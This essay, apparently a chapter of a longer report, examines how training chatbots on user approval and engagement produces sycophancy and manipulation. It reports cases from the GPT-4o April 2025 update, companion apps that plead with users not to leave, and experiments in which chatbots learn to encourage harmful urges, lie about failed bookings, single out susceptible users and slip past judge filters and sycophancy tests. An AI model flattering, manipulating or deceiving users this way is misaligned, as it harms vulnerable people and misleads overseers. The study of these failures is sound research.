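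## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and companion apps

A chatbot can learn from people's approval without a camera, because many services let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

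OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, "fueling anger", urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions among the update's effects, alongside flattery. An assistant that makes people angry can still get good ratings, because people can be angry with someone else and pleased with the assistant. If a user complains about a colleague, a reply that calls the colleague's behaviour outrageous may leave the user angrier and still earn a thumbs-up, while a reply that offers the colleague's side may not. OpenAI did not publish how often the model fuelled anger, or whether such replies earned better ratings than calmer ones.

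### How the rewards combined

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves.

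The April update combined several changes, including some to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not explain what the primary signal measured.

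Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two scores, and the model can give either a frank or a flattering reply to a bad business plan.

| Reply | Primary score | User-rating score | Total, weighted 80% and 20% | Total, weighted 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

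The primary signal always scores the frank reply higher, but the flattering reply has the higher combined score once user ratings carry 40% of the weight. OpenAI has not published its actual formula or weights.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and did not attribute the sycophancy to the ratings alone. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the ratings, which would have been necessary to isolate their effect.

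### Why testing did not stop the update

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups tends to do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B test was not an independent check. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

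*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The test therefore acted as an outer loop, and could have favoured a flattering version even if training had used no thumbs ratings.

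OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the HH update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. Teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the late March version that OpenAI restored was also among those its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The reward that OpenAI introduced in April can't explain the flattery already present in March.

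In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This would help if people tire of flattery. But HH also did well on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up. And in the simulated recommenders, crediting later results gave a system an incentive to change its users.

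### Training on head-to-head choices

An older source of flattery may have been ChatGPT's practice of showing users two responses and asking which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that ChatGPT did this millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal for GPT-4o, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person who worked on GPT-4o described training a language model to share users' preferences, then using it in an algorithm that maximises the score. That language model is a reward model built from the choices of ordinary users instead of paid experts.

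Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people also choose between two answers. According to the article, the approach significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, and one person called the increase a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

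Comparisons have an advantage over thumbs ratings because the data need not come mainly from people with strong feelings. A mildly pleased user may never press a thumbs button, but if that user picks one of two responses, the choice can count as much as a delighted user's. The more flattering response can still win, however. Schechner and colleagues describe no test of GPT-4o against an otherwise identical model trained without LUPO. Their sources' accounts are therefore good evidence that OpenAI trained on users' choices and that usage rose, but weaker evidence of how much of the flattery came from those choices.

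### From GPT-4o to its successors

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The extent to which the chatbot caused these crises is disputed, and OpenAI argues that some of the people might have become ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the finding is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a chatbot is good for its users.

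In August 2025, OpenAI made its next default model, GPT-5, less agreeable. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful.

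OpenAI thus limited its use of these signals but did not stop using them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, the company continuously trains a router on signals that include how often users prefer each response. The router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. This use is narrower than LUPO because the router selects a model and does not write the reply.

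OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from a small group of devoted users. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had considered feedback about GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. Users who set the warmth themselves have at least asked for it, whereas LUPO applied the average user's taste to everyone.

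### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, and earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) focuses on the moment when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest.

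The researchers audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. Examples of manipulation included protesting that the user was leaving too soon, describing the harm of being abandoned, and hinting at something the user would miss.

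| App | Manipulative answers, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The average was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast. The conversations were too short for the answers to have depended on a long relationship. But the users were simulated, so the audit does not show how often real users receive such answers.

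To measure the effect on people, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell, received one of six scripted answers, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the answers, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to stop using such an app.

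| Companion's answer | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protested that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begged the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

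Every manipulative answer kept people chatting longer than the friendly goodbye. Because people were randomly assigned to the answers, this is strong evidence that the manipulative answers caused the longer chats, at least in a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot. The hint worked best. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

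The reasons people stayed are less certain, because participants rated their emotions only after the chat ended. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the hint's effect on messages, words and time. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after all five manipulative answers, but not for the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that angry people sent brief, sharp corrections. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increases, though guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

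These differences would affect what a system learns in training. Provoking an angry retort would earn much more reward if the system were rewarded for the number of messages than if it were rewarded for minutes of use. A reward based on whether people keep using the app for months might discourage begging and grabbing, which made people want to quit, but not the hint. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI has reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so similar hints also appear outside companion apps.

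Continuing to chat is also a poor sign that a person wants to, so a system that learned from replies would count even "I really have to go" as a success. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative answer. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), long-term users describe subtler pressure from companions that kept ending messages with questions inviting them to disclose more. One man's companion comforted him when he felt low, then pressed him to describe exactly how much better he felt. Another man's companion wished him a good day at school and asked to hear about it that night, which a caring friend might also do.

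Few rules address such behaviour directly. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for an extra minute of chat. In the United States, most chatbot bills that state lawmakers have introduced in the past two years concern disclosure rather than manipulative design, according to *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026). Reminders that a companion is software may not weaken these appeals much, since participants in the farewell experiment knew they were talking to an AI and stayed anyway.

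### Training, design or imitation?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the appeals came from optimisation, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. However, some companies train companions on engagement, and their methods show how an incentive for such appeals could arise.

Chai is the best-documented early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would send another message. The chatbot generated several replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%.

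Under this rule, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, however gracious it is. Saying "good night" scores badly because the user leaves. Hinting at a secret scores well if the user asks what it is. The rule therefore creates an incentive to delay goodbyes, which even myopic training would not hide.

Training on thumbs-ups can have the opposite effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the social chatbots Meta trains for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A model that predicts thumbs-ups may therefore learn to favour a warm goodbye, along with the flattery that often accompanies it. Whether a farewell counts as a success can depend on which reaction the company records.

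But engagement training does not reliably predict which apps manipulate. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative answers among the five apps that gave any. Talkie had one of the highest, and its maker, MiniMax, describes training on how long users stay and when they ask for a different reply. Before mid-2024, MiniMax also judged new models largely by A/B tests of measures such as time spent and number of turns, another outer loop that could favour replies that delay a goodbye. The companies' accounts cover different periods and may not apply to the models that the researchers audited.

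The coaxing could also come from the apps' design. MiniMax checks whether its characters provide "hooks" that invite a reply, so at least some of the coaxing is deliberate. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but it differs from the other apps in its purpose, how it makes money, and perhaps its training.

A companion may also be imitating fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character with the personality of a jealous lover might object to a goodbye even if it was never trained on engagement. Chai's 2023 chatbot had learned from novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Characters in novels often plead with each other to stay.

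These causes are hard to separate, as Meta's experience shows. Meta based its main reward on trained annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. It also predicted whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help select training examples because it considered them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Seven of the eight models it released increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. Over the project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues did not report how the chatbots responded when users said goodbye.

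The exception among the eight used far more emojis. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred it 70.7% of the time, but users who engaged with it did so 2.9% less than users of the previous model. Training had raised the predicted score without raising the engagement it was supposed to predict. In a related experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward could not favour emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They conclude that the model had copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

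The same could happen with emotional appeals. A chatbot that has played a needy character for twenty messages may become needier during training even if the reward does not favour neediness. To show that engagement training teaches a companion to resist goodbyes, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without the engagement reward, give them the same characters and conversations, and compare their answers. The farewell audit and the companies' reports contain no such comparison, although researchers have run similar experiments with other chatbots, using simulated or real ratings.

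## Experiments that train language models on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. Meta trained one on reactions from real users. Other experiments have rewarded models for longer conversations or trained them to win over a simulated audience.

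### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and used the updated model in the next round. They trained it with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs only examples labelled good or bad, rather than pairs of replies to the same message.

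Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied most of the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the rest. The models scored each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They used this method because language models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally. As a result, the chatbot learned only from the strongest reactions.

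The experiment had four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another language model.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence | Encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | A ticket or reservation, although the booking tool always failed | Claim that the booking had worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
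| Action advice | Advice on whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | An opinion on a political topic | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot gave almost no harmful replies outside action advice, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. It could improve its ratings only if it happened to produce harmful replies, which its safety training made rare. It still learned them within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to do it unnoticed.

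Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. Some of this behaviour carried over to new tasks. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

The reward in all four settings was approval, and the researchers did not measure emotion. Some situations involved anger. In one, a user wondered whether it would feel good to yell at a coworker who had spilled coffee on important documents. A reply urging the user to yell might have increased both approval and anger, but the researchers scored only whether replies were harmful.

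These results depend on simulated users who rated bad behaviour highly. In the action-advice experiment, for instance, users who took the risk always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments are strong evidence that training on such ratings can produce harmful behaviour, but they cannot show how often real people would give them.

### Singling out 2% of users

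Many people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority still rewarded encouragement of the addiction. Notes that accompanied each conversation described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

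Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else appropriately. This behavior gets the highest ratings if, for example, susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
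| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.90 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises average satisfaction by only 0.12, but it is still the best strategy. A company that tracked only this average would see a slight improvement and no sign of the harm.

In another version, the notes distinguished susceptible users from the others only by saying that they liked red rather than blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes called susceptible users "gullible". The researchers suspect that this word had made the original model more careful.

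When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot had difficulty identifying susceptible users from one message but identified them easily from two. The second message was the user's response to the chatbot's first reply, so the chatbot could use it much as the probing car used drivers' responses.

When the opening situations were identical, the chatbot made more mistakes. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot that is unsure about a user can still get higher ratings on average by risking such mistakes. With the illustrative ratings above, this happens when it encourages any user who is more than 50% likely to be susceptible.

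Targeted behaviour was also hard to detect. Training had little effect on scores in standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language even when every user was susceptible, and no effect when only 2% of users were. A test that contains none of the cues the chatbot has learned may never trigger the harmful replies.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It advised a restaurant owner trying to stay off methamphetamine to take "a small hit" to get through the week, after reasoning that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. When the researchers changed his character traits but kept his message the same, the chatbot warned him about relapsing. This comparison is more informative than the reasoning, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced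 its reply.

### Safety training and judges

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety examples, taken from public collections of better and worse replies, into every round of training. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful urges in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, which made it look safer than it was.

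They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a longer set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed
- the general instruction again, but with harmful conversations kept as examples of what to avoid

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. This avoided telling them that the booking tool had failed, and it was harder to recognise as deception.

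The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed much of the subtler steering. The researchers had even told it that hiding a booking error from the user counted as deception.

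In every version, users' ratings still determined which of the remaining conversations counted as good, so training favoured the replies that pleased users most among those the judge allowed. A stricter judge would allow fewer replies, but training would still reward the model for finding ones that the judge misses.

### Training on hearts at Meta

In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. OpenAI did not report a comparison of this kind for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

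Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They included extra examples with hearts to bring their share of the data to 10%. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.

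Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Outcome | Hearts not rewarded | Weight of 0.1 on hearts | Weight of 0.3 on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

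The heavier weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% (95% confidence interval about 19% to 37%). The lighter weight raised it by 9.7%, but its 95% interval runs from less than 1% to 19%. Both intervals may be too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can send many.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a model that predicts which reply annotators would prefer, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. On the usual scale for such models, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time.

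The version with the heavier weight also overused phrases that tended to get hearts, such as "bye, sending love!" It sometimes said goodbye in every message, most often when the user had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to imitate the end of a conversation before the user had finished.

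The experiment rewarded users' approval and did not measure their emotions. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This suggests that it pleased people who wanted warmth, but not that they were highly aroused, since many of the messages that earned hearts were gentle farewells or encouragement. The reward model also distinguished poorly between true and false answers, so a kind but mistaken reply could score well.

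Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. A 10-percentage-point higher share of messages with hearts on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who like a chatbot may leave more hearts and also return more often. The comparison of the three versions measured hearts, so it cannot show whether training for hearts brought people back.

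Meta's later work on social chatbots made less use of hearts. Nie and colleagues tested a model that predicted them, but left it out of their final method for choosing training examples. One measure of engagement rose by 10.6% when they used prompts from conversations with the latest chatbot instead of earlier versions. This is evidence from real users that repeating the cycle of deployment and training can make a chatbot more engaging, although annotators' preferences supplied most of the reward.

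### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai rewarded longer use, but its reward model only selected among the chatbot's replies and did not change the chatbot's parameters. The system could therefore favour emotional appeals that the chatbot happened to produce, but could not teach it new ones.

Over 30 days, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one. The third predicted whether the user would do both.

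| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. A reply that prolongs a conversation may do little to bring the user back a month later. Similarly, the companions' pleading prolonged chats but made people want to quit the app.

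Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while choosing those likely to get all four lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance. Avoiding bad replies apparently lengthened conversations more than seeking top ratings did. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of some figures, so its smaller comparisons deserve caution.

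Irvine and colleagues did not measure emotion or check whether the chosen replies were manipulative. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms that optimise for user feedback, including Chai. They suggest that this training may have contributed. The cases cannot show that it did, because companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

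### Winning over a simulated audience

A model can also learn from an audience's choices between competing messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who read two messages and chose the one they preferred. Training then made the models more likely to write the message that the majority chose. In a version called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

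After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's, and Llama's won 52.4%. Their election messages won 53.0% and 54.9%, respectively, and their sales pitches won 50.5% and 55.9%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training.

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
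| Populist language in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, or about three percentage points. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts, although they also became more popular. The other increases were smaller, but they occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news story had reported at least 78.

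The populist messages come closest to provoking anger. For one candidate, the untrained model described a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But El and Zou only had a simulated audience choose which message it preferred. They did not measure whether readers felt angry, and a supporter might prefer the attack without becoming much more emotionally aroused.

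The link between popularity and harm is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose even though the pitches hardly won more often. The main results compare trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may have come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience liked.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the simulated result for sales, but El and Zou did not repeat the test for election messages or posts, where inflammatory language matters more.

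### Do real users reward harmful replies?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either simulation, whether with real users or with models released in 2026. Williams and colleagues note that repeating their experiment on real people would be costly and could be unethical, since it might mean giving harmful advice to people in trouble.

However, ratings from real users support one of its assumptions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort people's beliefs, lead them to adopt values that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a person's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

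In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average. Some users later regretted what they had done, such as sending a personal message the chatbot had written. A thumbs-up given during the conversation would not reflect that regret.

Some of the replies may have made people angrier. Claude sometimes emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or called people in their lives "toxic" or "narcissistic". But Sharma and colleagues did not measure anger, and users may give more thumbs-ups in personal conversations regardless of what the chatbot says. Their results also cannot show that training on ratings caused these replies.

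Another test used a preference model, a kind of reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices. Replacing users' ratings with such a model would therefore not reliably remove the incentive.

A thumbs-up does not show whether a reply shared a user's outrage, flattered them or calmed them down. To tell these apart, a company could run an experiment like Meta's and briefly ask users how they feel, as Piccardi and colleagues did in their experiment on X. It could then see whether the version that earned more hearts also left people more excited, angrier or more content.

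## Which training choices strengthen or weaken the pressure

Meta's experiment with hearts changed only one thing between versions. Most of the other systems differ in several ways at once, including their horizon, which is how far ahead training or planning counts the results of an action. The table compares them.

| Case | What earned reward | Horizon | Source of feedback | Could the system choose what to provoke? | Did training cause the provocation? |
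|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing car | Less uncertainty about the driver, and good driving | A short sequence of actions | The driver | Yes, by planning manoeuvres | No, researchers wrote the incentive into the planner |
| Retrained predictor of anger (worked example) | Accuracy | The current round | People affected by the predictions | No, the service acted on its predictions | Yes in the calculation, as a side effect |
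| Simulated news recommender | Accuracy | One step in training, 10 in selection | Simulated readers | Yes, by choosing topics | Selection increased drift in interests; the simulation had no emotions |
| Simulated political recommender | Clicks | 30 recommendations | Simulated readers | Yes, by choosing sources | Yes, for polarisation |
| X's feed | Predicted replies, likes and other actions | One post | Users | Only among posts people had written | The ranking amplified anger, but nobody isolated the effect of training |
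| Facebook's angry reaction | Reactions and other engagement | One post | Users | Only among posts people had written | No controlled test |
| AI rally driver | Estimated arousal | A run of the game | Records of earlier players | Yes, by driving | Yes, for estimated arousal |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs ratings and other signals | One reply, but daily return in A/B tests | Users and other sources | Yes, by writing replies | Plausible, but OpenAI published no test that isolates it |
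| Chai's companions | Chance of another message | The next message | Users | Only among replies the chatbot had generated | Not tested |
| Chatbot trained on simulated ratings | Ratings | One or two replies | Simulated users | Yes, by writing replies | Yes, for harmful replies |
| Meta's chatbot | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | One reply | Users, through a reward model | Yes, by writing replies | Yes, for replies that earn hearts |

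The experiments that best isolate the effect of training measured polarisation, harmful advice or hearts. The best evidence about real people's anger comes from X, but nobody outside the company could vary the training there.

### How far ahead training looks

As in the simulated recommenders, a system trained myopically no longer gains from preparing a reader for later reactions, for example by leading her to follow an account that will annoy her for months. It still gains from an insult that she answers within a minute.

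A longer training horizon can strengthen or weaken the pressure, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person who judges outcomes differently as their preferences, beliefs or emotions change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. The system therefore gains from converting Bob only if training counts at least three steps.

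In another example, clickbait pleases a reader immediately but makes her lose trust in the service. A myopic system always chooses the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Provocation can follow either pattern. A companion's begging resembles the clickbait, since it prolonged chats but made people want to quit. The annoying account is more like Bob's conspiracy theories, because it benefits the service later. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple class of cases in which a system can permanently change how a person judges things. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, changing the person is the best strategy over a long enough horizon, because any reward lost at the start eventually becomes negligible.

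Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over up to 10 steps, but it did not become significantly more harmful than when trained over one or two. Training was unstable, so they attribute the result to their method and do not conclude that long horizons are safe.

How much of a conversation counts as one step also matters. If a company collects one rating at the end of a conversation and credits it to every message, even "myopic" training can reward a chatbot for upsetting a user early and comforting them before the rating.

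### Choosing between versions

A company can train every version of a model myopically and still reward preparation when it decides which version to keep. Suppose version A of a feed gets 100 replies a day from its test group. Version B gets 98 on the first day, but it leads people to follow more irritating accounts, so its daily replies rise by 2 each day. A one-day A/B test favours A. The versions are tied at 300 total replies after three days, and a week-long test favours B by 728 to 700.

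Version B may differ from version A only by chance. This outer loop's horizon is the length of the test, regardless of the horizon used in training.

An outer loop's influence on behaviour depends on what it selects. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training is unusually powerful because it copies the learners' parameters, not just settings such as the learning rate, and does so many times in one run. A company that launches the winner of each A/B test and trains the next version from it does much the same, but more slowly. Selection shapes behaviour less if the company uses the tests only to choose a learning rate and then trains a new model from scratch.

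Selection also happens within a training run, when developers save copies of a model and keep the best. Williams and colleagues evaluated the copy with the highest reward, because they expected that a company would choose it. If users reward provocation, developers who select this way will tend to choose a provocative copy.

Shortening A/B tests would reduce the advantage a version gains from preparing users, but the company would also miss harms that take weeks to appear. Moving users between versions every day, as in context swapping, would mean that one version's preparation partly benefited its rivals, but it would also make long-term effects harder to measure. With either change, a test that counts replies would still favour posts that immediately anger people. To prevent that, the company would have to judge versions by a different measure, such as whether people say they want to see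 similar posts.

### Who supplies the feedback

Feedback from the people a system affects is cheap and plentiful, but the system can learn to exploit the person giving it. Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers a user's history can learn what works on similar users. Annotators who chat with the model lose some of this protection, because their messages reveal something about them.

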